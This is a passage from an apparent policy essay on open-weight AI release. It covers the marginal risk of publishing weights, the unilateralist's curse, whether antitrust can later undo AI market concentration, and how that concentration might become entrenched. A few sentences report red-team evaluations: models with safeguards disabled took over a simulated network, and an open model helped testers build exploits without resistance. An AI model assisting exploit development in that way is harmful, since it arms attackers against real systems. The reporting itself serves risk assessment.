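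In the other case, adversaries get a substitute sooner, after an average of six months (λ_S = 2) against two years for defenders (λ_D = 0.5). If the model were equally useful to both, the release would add only 0.14 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders. Supporters of open weights usually have this situation in mind. But Commey supposes that the model is five times as useful to adversaries, which raises their gain to 0.68, slightly more than the defenders'. So even if spies and organised criminals will soon have a substitute, a release does not necessarily help defenders more.

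Both cases leave out opportunistic attackers, Commey's term for people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but cannot steal or distil one. Withholding probably works best against this group. Their rate λ is close to zero, so e^(−λt) is close to 1 and the release gives them nearly the whole of q. A release might greatly increase what an angry teenager can do while adding almost nothing to the abilities of a foreign intelligence service.

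This holds only if nobody else publishes. An opportunistic attacker cannot steal a model but can easily download a rival's. If a rival would publish an equivalent after four months on average, the rate is at least 3 a year for everyone, including the teenager. At a rate of 3, the release adds 78% of q after one month but only 5% after a year. Commey's formulas treat each group's wait as independent, so they do not describe a rival release that supplies everyone on the same day. How much opportunistic attackers gain depends almost entirely on whether another *open* release is coming, while a state may have several other ways to get an equivalent model.

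Proposition 3 compares release with controlled access overall. After a release, adversaries have the model at once, and it no longer matters how quickly they could have found a substitute. Under control it matters a lot, since the faster they find one, the less harm control prevents. There may therefore be a rate of substitution above which release is the better policy. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to the adversaries' capability, this threshold is

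λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Here θ is how much better control would be than release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. Commey's baseline discount rate is 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when adversaries would find a substitute within about three years on average. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, and release is better only when they would find one within about nine months on average.

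There may also be no threshold. When θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse or the lasting harm from release is so large that control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. When θ is 0 or less, the benefits of release are so large that release is better even if adversaries would never find one.

These formulas are not a sound basis for real policy. Commey describes his parameter values as illustrative assumptions, and he uses the same kind of values in a fuller comparison that includes staged releases. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about a year for a substitute and defenders wait about seventeen months, much longer than the lags Epoch and AISI measured. Those waits may be reasonable if people need time to put a model to use, but the result depends heavily on such inputs. He also treats access as all or nothing, so a model that is nearly as good either counts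 as an adequate substitute or does not count at all.

### The first model with a capability

An average lag describes capabilities that open developers have already matched, and AISI warns against relying on it for new ones. AISI's estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close within about five months. According to Mantell and Stewart, it scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5. The reply held up fairly well in that case, but nobody could have known in April that it would.

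Newer closed models have since gone further. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting any route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models were given only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it. Real companies may be harder to break into, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, anyone who openly released a model with this ability today could not claim that an open substitute existed unless another developer had one ready.

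*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This threshold seems too lenient, because an open model that only equalled Astra would be the first to give criminals the same ability without OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits without any resistance.

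### How releases change the lag

How soon an equivalent model appears depends partly on what developers do, so a developer that says "an equivalent will appear in four months anyway" is wrong to treat the lag as fixed. Open developers start from one another's weights, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did with a model from Alibaba. They may also distil closed models, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing with Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trails so far behind American models on cyber exploits. Perhaps hosts block so many dangerous requests that a distiller gets few useful answers to copy.

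A release may therefore speed up rivals' next models as well as making its own capability available sooner. The four-month figure comes from a period when many developers have published weights and closed developers have sold access to anyone who pays. If several of these developers stopped, the next open model might take much longer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes shortening the lag by having closed American laboratories sell "distillation rights" to American developers of open models.

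The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Astral Codex Ten estimates that closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, which suggests that no single release changes the lag much. It also points out that people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it as a leading laboratory could. GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview even though Anthropic's limits on access must have made that model harder to distil. A single release probably shortens the lag by weeks rather than years, but a hundred releases could matter much more.

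### When every developer cites the others

Developers already use marginal risk to assess their own releases. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), written for the release of gpt-oss, gives extra weight to how much a model adds to existing technology, because nobody can do much about an open model after its release. Its comparison models included the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same.

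On those figures, gpt-oss added little. But the best models on the test, some of them open, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Each new model can add little risk even when existing models are already dangerous, and DeepSeek and Moonshot could now cite gpt-oss to justify their next releases.

If three developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model in the same week, each can truthfully say that holding its own model back would make no difference, since the other two will publish. The marginal risk of each release is zero, yet the danger would not arise if all three held back. Similarly, if each new open model is only 3% more capable than the last, no single release looks important, but after twenty releases the best open model is 80% more capable. A regulator could guard against this by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date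 instead of with the previous month's release.

The size of the effect therefore depends on who is deciding. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure the best American one, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Amazon alone had withheld Ergo, or the US government had banned American open models, a criminal could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. If the American and Chinese governments both restricted such models, there might be no comparable substitute for years, and nearly all of the danger would depend on their decision. The reply is therefore much stronger against one developer holding back alone than against an agreement that covers everyone able to publish.

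Hedlin uses this to argue for more American open models. He thinks that abstaining would leave the market to Chinese models that may be more dangerous, and that an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had leading open models to restrict. That could be right, but the United States would have to add to the supply first in the hope of limiting it later. For now there is little coordination. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

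### The unilateralist's curse

Without an agreement, the most optimistic developer can decide for all the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on its own judgement, the group takes the action more often than it should, even if all the members care only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

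Suppose five developers each have a similar model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. This can happen without any of them being reckless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, relates the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to publish should ask what the others have noticed.

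In this setting the curse depends on premise 1. If developers could recall their models, one that published by mistake could defer to the other four and withdraw its model. Because it can't, a single mistaken release is permanent, whereas another developer can still correct a mistaken decision to withhold by publishing. Irreversibility therefore matters even when most individual releases change little.

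Real developers differ from this example in one way that lowers the risk and another that raises it. They read much of the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always judged alike, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to 10%. But they are not purely altruistic. A developer that expects a release to win it customers and attention has a motive to find the model safe, so its chance of error may be well above 10%.

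Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage members of a group from acting alone. For open weights, this might mean that a developer publishes a possibly dangerous model only if most of the others able to build one would also consider it safe. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. This is a reasonable objection to asking for consensus before every release, but it is less convincing for models that might help someone start a pandemic, because most of the unilateral actions that turned out well could not have gone wrong on that scale.

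The curse also limits how much a developer can rely on its rivals' plans. If people can already download an equivalent model, the developer can fairly say that its own release will change little. It has much weaker grounds for saying so if it only expects a rival to publish such a model, since the rival may be planning to publish because it expects others to do the same.

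## Whether antitrust can undo concentration later

If a developer withholds its weights and nobody else publishes an equivalent, it may end up with few serious competitors. Premise 3 is that a government can correct this afterwards. The usual tool is antitrust law. In the United States, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and injured companies can sue a firm that monopolises a market.

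"Correct" can mean several things, and antitrust does some of them much better than others. A court can order a company to stop breaking the law, for example by banning a type of contract. Restoring competition is harder, because rivals that have spent ten years short of customers, data and investment don't recover as soon as the contracts end. Making up for the lost years is harder still. A company that can prove an injury may sue for three times its losses, but damages don't cover startups that were never founded or products that were never invented. Ending unlawful conduct would therefore not be enough to make premise 3 true.

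Lawyers divide antitrust remedies into structural and behavioural. A structural remedy changes who owns a business, usually by making the company sell part of its operations. A behavioural remedy leaves the company whole but restricts how it acts, for instance by requiring it to share data with rivals. A sale happens once, and afterwards the new owner has its own reasons to compete. Behavioural rules can start sooner and are easier to adjust, but they eventually expire, and until then someone has to enforce them against a company that would profit from evading them.

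### Whether monopolies outlast legal mistakes

Antitrust scholars have their own version of the asymmetry argument, which Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, set out in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). If a court wrongly permits a monopolistic practice, he argued, high prices attract competitors and the harm shrinks over time. But if it wrongly condemns a useful practice, the decision becomes a precedent, and every company must avoid the practice until a court overturns the ruling. Easterbrook granted that competitors may take a long time to arrive and that the public loses in the meantime. He still thought that markets correct monopolies more readily than the legal system corrects its own errors, and he wanted plaintiffs to pass several preliminary tests, such as proving market power, before a court examined a practice in detail.

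The formula used earlier for misuse also works here. Suppose a monopoly costs the public $10 billion in its first year, and competition removes a fifth of the remaining harm every year. The total is 10/(1 − 0.8), or $50 billion. A mistaken ban that costs $3 billion a year for thirty years costs $90 billion, so Easterbrook would be right to worry more about the ban. But if competition removes only a twentieth of the harm each year, the monopoly costs $200 billion and failing to act is the worse mistake. The figures are invented, but they show that his conclusion depends on how quickly monopolies erode.

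Jonathan Baker, a law professor who had run the FTC's economics bureau, argued in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015) that Easterbrook's followers overestimate how reliably new competitors appear, since a monopolist can often keep them out. He also thought they overestimate how long mistaken precedents last, since the Supreme Court has narrowed or overruled many of them.

There are historical examples on both sides. The Supreme Court abandoned a 1967 rule against restricting where dealers could resell goods after only ten years, but it took ninety-six years to abandon its 1911 ban on minimum resale prices. As for monopolies, Google's large profits did not attract a rival that could reduce its share of American searches, which the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts at 80% in 2009 and nearly 90%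 in 2020.

Defenders of premise 3 can't easily rely on Easterbrook. He thinks concentration tends to correct itself, but mostly through markets, and he regards mistaken legal interventions as the errors that last. A supporter who cites him must explain why a mistaken ban on open weights would be easier to undo than a mistaken precedent. A legislature can repeal a ban, though the companies the ban protects from competition would lobby to keep it. His warning applies much more to governments than to developers, because a developer that voluntarily withholds a model sets no precedent.

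### The Google search case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over search in October 2020. Google was paying Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly. He found that the contracts closed about half the market to rivals and deprived them of data on searches and clicks, which a search engine needs in order to improve.

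Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. He rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser because he found the causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, but it may no longer demand exclusivity. Its default agreements must now end after one year (Badini, 2025, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*). Google must also give approved competitors, including AI companies, some of its search data, and supply them with search results for five years while they build their own systems. Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and its rules last six years.

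Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked to pause the data-sharing. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, gives the company's view that people use Google because they want to, and that compulsory sharing would endanger privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products. The Justice Department and the states appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The government filed its brief on 21 October, and a month later the appeals court set oral argument for January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. The court will therefore rule more than six years after the complaint, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

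The case has ended the exclusive contracts, a little over five years after it began, but has done much less to restore competition. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google still had not had to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The committee advising on the remedy had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for deciding who counts as a competitor. Mehta expected the data-sharing to take years to have much effect. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) reports that Google's share of searches shows no sign of shrinking. That group campaigns for tougher enforcement, and six months without any shared data is a short test, but the market cannot yet be called competitive.

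The government's appeal focuses on the payments. Mehta recognised that phone and browser companies would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more than its rivals, but he feared that a ban would hurt those companies and perhaps raise the price of phones. The government replies that a court must first ensure its remedy will restore competition, and may consider harm to third parties only when choosing among remedies that would do so. Otherwise, it argues, the most successful monopolists would get the weakest remedies, because their customers and partners depend on them most. That would be a serious problem for premise 3, since correcting a monopoly becomes more disruptive the longer a government waits. The government also admits that a later ban on payments could not undo the harm consumers suffer in the meantime. It has not appealed the decision about Chrome, so Google would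 keep the browser even if the government won on every point.

AI made the delay more harmful. When the suit began, chatbots hardly competed with search engines, but by the time Mehta chose his remedies, he could treat them as a possible threat to Google. The government agrees that they are, but warns that this chance for competition may disappear if Google uses its search profits to buy default placement again. In a brief described by PPC Land, technology policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali argue that those profits had already paid for Google's position in AI. They say the monopoly spread into AI while the courts were still dealing with search.

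### Google's advertising business and Meta

A second Google case went faster but ended in much the same way. The Justice Department sued in January 2023 over the software that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the tool that publishers use to manage their advertising space and for the exchange where they auction it. Google had tied the two together, so publishers had to use the tool to get full access to the exchange. The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell the exchange, AdX. She refused on 2 September 2026 and instead ordered it to change its conduct.

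Her reasons, unsealed two weeks later, would apply to many technology companies. She would not order a sale without a strong causal link between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly, and she found that lawful factors had also contributed to Google's position, as National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains. She thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", as quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* reports that during the trial she said the market was changing too fast for anyone to know what it would look like in three to five years. She also said then that Google could probably delay a sale for years by appealing, while behavioural rules could start within a year.

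The rules may still do some good. Google must let competing software receive live bids from AdX, and the government's expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing policies would by itself cut the exchange's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling substantial relief and credited its trial team with extracting further concessions from Google. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. The European Commission concluded that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that the American rules will last six years, against the fifteen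 the government wanted. It also reports that Google will appeal the finding against its publisher tool.

The FTC did worse against Meta. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and American regulators allowed both deals. In December 2020 the FTC sued to reverse them. A federal judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly, and the FTC appealed, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* reports. The same appeals court will hear that case in January 2027.

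The FTC's appeal largely argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that competition from TikTok and YouTube means it has no monopoly now (Koenig 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). If Meta is right, the market did roughly what Easterbrook predicted. If the FTC is right, a company can escape liability by outlasting the lawsuit. Either way, no court corrected anything, so a supporter of premise 3 who means correction by governments can't count Meta as a success.

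After the advertising ruling, the two federal agencies had failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Their cases against Amazon and Apple had yet to go to trial.

### The older cases

Earlier cases were not much quicker, although one of them did end in a break-up.

| Case | Complaint | Result | Time to that result |
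|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the case in January 1982 | 13 years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up in January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Behavioural rules in November 2002, after an appeals court overturned a break-up order | 4½ years |
| Google search | October 2020 | Behavioural rules in force from February 2026, under appeal | Over 5 years |
| Meta | December 2020 | FTC lost in November 2025, appeal pending | Nearly 5 years |
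| Google advertising | January 2023 | Judge refused a break-up in September 2026 and chose behavioural rules | Over 3½ years |

The AT&T case is the strongest precedent for premise 3. AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional ones, and competition in long-distance calls grew. But the local companies largely kept their monopolies, and in 2005 one of the seven bought what remained of AT&T. AT&T was also unusually easy to divide because it already ran its local services through separate regional subsidiaries, whereas an AI developer with one research team and one family of models has no such divisions.

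The government pursued its case against IBM for thirteen years and won no remedy, while smaller and cheaper computers weakened IBM's hold on the industry anyway. Some historians credit the lawsuit with encouraging IBM to sell its software separately from its machines, which helped independent software companies get started. A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour without a verdict, though it is hard to know whether the company would have made the same changes without the lawsuit.

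Microsoft had used restrictive contracts and other means to protect Windows from a rival web browser. The final decree limited those contracts and made Microsoft disclose technical information so that competitors' server software could work with Windows. The appeals court upheld the disclosure requirement in 2004, even though Microsoft's refusal to disclose such information had played no part in the finding against it. Windows still dominated personal computers when the decree expired in 2011. By then people were doing more of their computing on the web and on phones, and supporters of the case say the decree stopped Microsoft from taking over those markets too. They may well be right, but there is no way to know what would have happened without the lawsuit.

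An antitrust case that takes four or five years is quick, but AI changes a great deal in that time. When the government sued Google in October 2020, OpenAI's newest large language model was GPT-3. If the government had sued OpenAI instead and the case had taken as long, an order to license the model named in the complaint would have given competitors GPT-3 in 2026.

### What compulsory licensing did in 1956

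The best evidence that a court order can revive competition comes from an earlier suit against AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network as the Bell System. In 1949 the government accused the company of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement of January 1956 kept the company intact, but required it to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free and to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

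In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect on later inventions. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers compared other companies' citations of Bell patents with citations of patents of the same age and technical field that belonged to other owners. If citations of the two groups moved together before the decree and diverged afterward, the decree was probably the reason. They found a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents. In an earlier working-paper version, they estimated the increase at about 17% over the first five years and found that young and small companies produced most of it.

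The increase came entirely from other industries. Watzinger and colleagues found no effect in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturing arm, so a competitor using Bell's patents for free had almost nobody to sell to. They conclude that compulsory licensing works only where the dominant company cannot shut rivals out of the product market.

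This is encouraging evidence for premise 3, since the benefits were real and reached companies that Bell had never competed with. But it supports a narrower claim than premise 3 makes, because licensing did nothing to restore competition in the market that Bell had closed, and it came seven years after the complaint. Anyone could already read Bell's patents, and the decree removed only the legal barrier to using them. By contrast, a court that ordered a developer to license secret weights would also have to make the developer hand them over.

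### When withholding breaks no law

In each of these cases, the government had to accuse the company of unlawful conduct, because American law does not forbid monopoly itself. Mehta distinguished Google's exclusionary contracts from lawful growth that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historical accident". An AI developer that dominated its market because it had the best model and kept the weights to itself would appear to be acting lawfully.

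The leading case on refusing to share is *Verizon v. Trinko*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a customer of one of its rivals sued it for giving those rivals poor access. A 1996 statute already required Verizon to share its network, and the Court ruled that antitrust law added no further duty. It reasoned that compulsory sharing can weaken a company's incentive to build something valuable, that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms, and that negotiations between competitors might help them collude. The Court also gave the harm from mistaken condemnations as a reason not to expand liability, which is Easterbrook's argument. Anyone who expects antitrust to correct a monopoly later is therefore relying on courts that have partly accepted Easterbrook's case for restraint.

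The exceptions are narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, even though the arrangement had been profitable. The Supreme Court held the company liable, but in *Trinko* it described that ruling as close to the outer limit of the law. By analogy, an AI developer might be liable if it sold its rivals hosted access and then cut them off, at a loss to itself, to drive them out. A developer that had never shared its weights would have no earlier arrangement to end. The case would be harder if a developer had published its older models and withheld the new ones. It could still say that it had stopped for safety reasons, and a court would probably believe it if the model really were dangerous.

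The developer might also do something plainly unlawful, such as paying phone makers to exclude rival assistants. A court could then act, but both Google rulings suggest it might do little. Each judge refused to order a sale because the unlawful conduct did not account for enough of the monopoly. The case for breaking up a developer would likewise be weaker the more its position came from lawful withholding, and the court might ban the illegal contract but leave the developer's market position intact.

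The difficulty gets worse if the government requires withholding, because a company could hardly be liable for keeping its weights private when the law required it to. Developers that agreed among themselves to withhold weights would face greater antitrust risk, since the law treats agreements between competitors much more harshly than a single company's decision. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an agreement among engineers not to bid against one another on price. The engineers had argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept safety as a reason to avoid competition. An agreement to withhold dangerous models differs from one to avoid price competition, but a careful lawyer would still want the government's approval first.

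### Compelled release and other answers

A legislature could fill this gap by giving courts or a regulator the power to make a dominant developer share its models. The simplest order would be to publish the weights. But if the developer had withheld them because of a serious danger of misuse, and the danger remained, the order would cause the irreversible release that withholding was meant to prevent. Forced publication would be safe only if the model had since become harmless, and by then it may be too old to help competitors much.

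A regulator could instead order the developer to license the weights to a few approved rivals. Mehta's order on Google's data is a partial model. Competitors qualify for the data only if they meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to compete in the market. The order also shows how cautious a court can be, since it did not require Google to hand over its trained models or the details of its algorithms. Each licence would also give another organisation a copy of the weights that somebody could steal or leak, as happened with LLaMA.

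Compulsory hosted access would avoid that risk. The developer would keep the weights and safeguards but would have to serve competitors on the same terms as its own products. Rivals could build applications on the model, but they would still depend on a competitor, and they could not study or modify the model as freely as they could with their own copy. To limit this kind of dependence, Mehta capped the share of queries that a competitor could answer with Google's results at 40% in the first year, with a lower cap each year after that.

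A break-up might be easier for an AI developer than for a factory in one respect, because each successor company could take a complete copy of the weights without publishing them. But each would also need researchers and computing power, which can't be copied, and two companies would then have to keep the weights secure. If a legislature forced a developer that had broken no law to disclose its weights, the developer could demand compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

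Merger control works earlier, because regulators can block an acquisition before the two businesses become hard to separate, without proving that anyone has already monopolised a market. But they have to recognise the danger in time. They let Meta buy Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, eight years before ChatGPT made the value of such laboratories obvious. Merger control also does little when a developer grows large without acquisitions, by building a better model and keeping it private.

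New legislation has the widest reach because it can impose duties on companies that haven't broken any law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, does this for large "gatekeeper" companies. The Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act in April 2025, about a year after those duties took effect, which is fast compared with American antitrust litigation. But the fine concerned users' consent to combining their data, and it doesn't show that the law can restore competition. The Act's original list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models.

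The statute behind *Trinko* is a less hopeful example. In 1996 Congress ordered local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The incumbents fought the rules in court for years and won several times, and by 2005 the regulator had withdrawn the version most generous to competitors. Many of the competitors that had relied on leased lines then shrank or sold themselves to the incumbents.

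A government that restricts the publication of weights could avoid some of this by writing the correction into the restriction. For example, it could require any developer covered by the ban to offer hosted access on equal terms, and make the ban expire unless the legislature renewed it. The companies that benefit would then have to win a vote to keep their protection, whereas under premise 3 as people usually assume it, everyone else has to win a lawsuit or pass a new law to remove it.

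## How AI market power could become permanent, and whether open weights prevent it

One difficulty with premise 3 is that courts are slow. Another is that a monopoly may weaken the people who would correct it, such as rivals, dissatisfied customers and public officials. *Entrenchment* means concentration that persists for this reason. If withholding weights led to entrenchment, the result might be as hard to undo as a release, and "withhold now, correct later" would lose its main justification.

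The earlier arithmetic assumed that a monopoly does less harm each year. If the monopoly became entrenched, the yearly harm would stop shrinking, and the total harm would keep growing for as long as the monopoly lasted, as it does for a published model whose danger never fades.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. They expect intense competition among less capable models. This tendency doesn't by itself make a monopoly permanent, which also depends on how the leader could keep its position.

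### Fixed costs and computing power

A developer pays for training before it earns anything from a model, and the cost is the same however many customers it wins. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A leader with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a newcomer with 5 million has to recover $200. The leader can win more customers by charging less, or by charging the same and spending the difference on a better model.

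Fixed costs alone may not protect a leader for long. Models become outdated so quickly that the leader soon has to pay for a new one too, and a profitable market attracts investors who can fund a challenger. The barrier lasts longer if challengers have to buy what they need from their competitors.

There is some evidence that the AI supply chain is concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map investments, sales and partnerships among AI organisations. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all participants. One divided by the index gives the number of participants with equal shares that would produce the same result. This number was about 18 for computing and hardware (740 companies on the map), 28 for models (1,204 companies) and 38 for data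 (559 companies).

These shares are based on reported relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues think revenue shares would probably look more concentrated. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The top tenth of companies held a growing share of relationships, but the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same level of concentration also rose, which points to falling concentration.

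Microsoft and OpenAI had a reported investment tie in all 48 months the map covers, and OpenAI has committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and competes with it. A supplier in Google's position could raise a challenger's costs or put its own models first when chips are scarce, but it also earns money from the challenger's success, so it has a reason to keep selling.

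### Data and user feedback

When people use a model, they reveal which answers they accept, which they reject and what they try next. The developer can use this information to improve the model, attract more users and collect more information. Economists call this a data flywheel. Judge Mehta found a similar cycle in Google's search business.

A flywheel makes a lead permanent only if it adds to the lead faster than rivals erode it. Suppose a leader's advantage shrinks by 30% a year as rivals copy its methods, while feedback from its extra users restores 20%. The advantage then falls by 10% a year and eventually disappears. If feedback restores 40% instead, the advantage grows by 10% a year and rivals never catch up. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this kind of tipping point by varying the flywheel's strength to find where a market with several competing firms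 becomes a winner-takes-all monopoly. A simulation can show that such a point might exist, but it can't show which side of it the real market is on.

A market leader's users may also stop producing data that its rivals could have used. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* examines people who ask a chatbot their questions instead of posting them on a public website. Answers on a public site are available to every developer, but conversations with ChatGPT belong to OpenAI. The study warns that the first company to attract users could therefore benefit both from learning from them and from reducing the open data its competitors need.

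So far, having more user data does not seem to have been decisive for models' general ability. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in 2024, yet Anthropic's models overtook OpenAI's twice that year on Epoch AI's index. User data may matter more in narrow products, where a developer has few other ways to learn what customers want.

### Distribution and switching costs

A company can also keep customers who would prefer a rival's model. If it already supplies phones, office software or cloud services, it can give millions of people its own assistant without persuading each of them to choose it. Business customers may stay because they have spent months writing instructions, building tests and learning where its model tends to fail.

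*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer might exploit this experience. In its theoretical model, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI model. A customer adapts the AI model for an application, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The customer's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the established developer's model. Public disclosure also makes that model cheaper to adapt, but some of what the customer can reuse makes it easier to switch to the rival.

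The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns from experience:

- If the customer learns little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
- If the customer learns enough to be worth keeping, the developer still charges a high fee but discloses less, so that switching is harder. This is "Defend".
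- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use and can afford to disclose more again, because the customer's experience will keep it from leaving. This is "Dominate".

Openness and lock-in can therefore coexist. In the "Dominate" case, a customer can have a cheap, fairly open model and still find leaving too expensive.

Xu and colleagues find that a government requirement for full openness can backfire. If the developer can no longer keep the customer, it has no reason to offer a low introductory fee. It raises the fee, the customer invests less in adapting the model, and the public can end up worse off. The problem can disappear if the customer can take its experience to another model. The result comes from a theoretical model with two developers and one customer, so it is a warning about how companies might respond, not a forecast. Some real customers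 avoid relying on one supplier. Cursor, for example, builds its programming tool on models from several developers.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leading developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If the model makes research much faster, a small lead could become a large one before anyone else has a comparable model.

Suppose two developers are three months apart, and the leader builds a model that makes its research five times as fast. Over the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in fifteen months at its old pace. The rival then builds an equivalent model and speeds up too. It is still three months behind, but those three months now represent five times as much progress. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in ability keeps growing even though the delay stays the same.

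A four-month lag for open-weight models would then be much less reassuring than it is today. The developer could also keep its best model for internal use and not sell even hosted access, so rivals could not distil it and public rankings would not show how far ahead it was. If the developer published the weights instead, rivals would get the research assistant too, but they would still need enough computing power to run the experiments the assistant proposed.

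The same need for computing power might slow the leader down, because a model that suggests five times as many experiments doesn't provide the chips to run them. Researchers also change employers and take ideas with them. This mechanism still worries people more than the others because it could work within months, while even a fast antitrust case takes years.

### Influence over the people who would correct it

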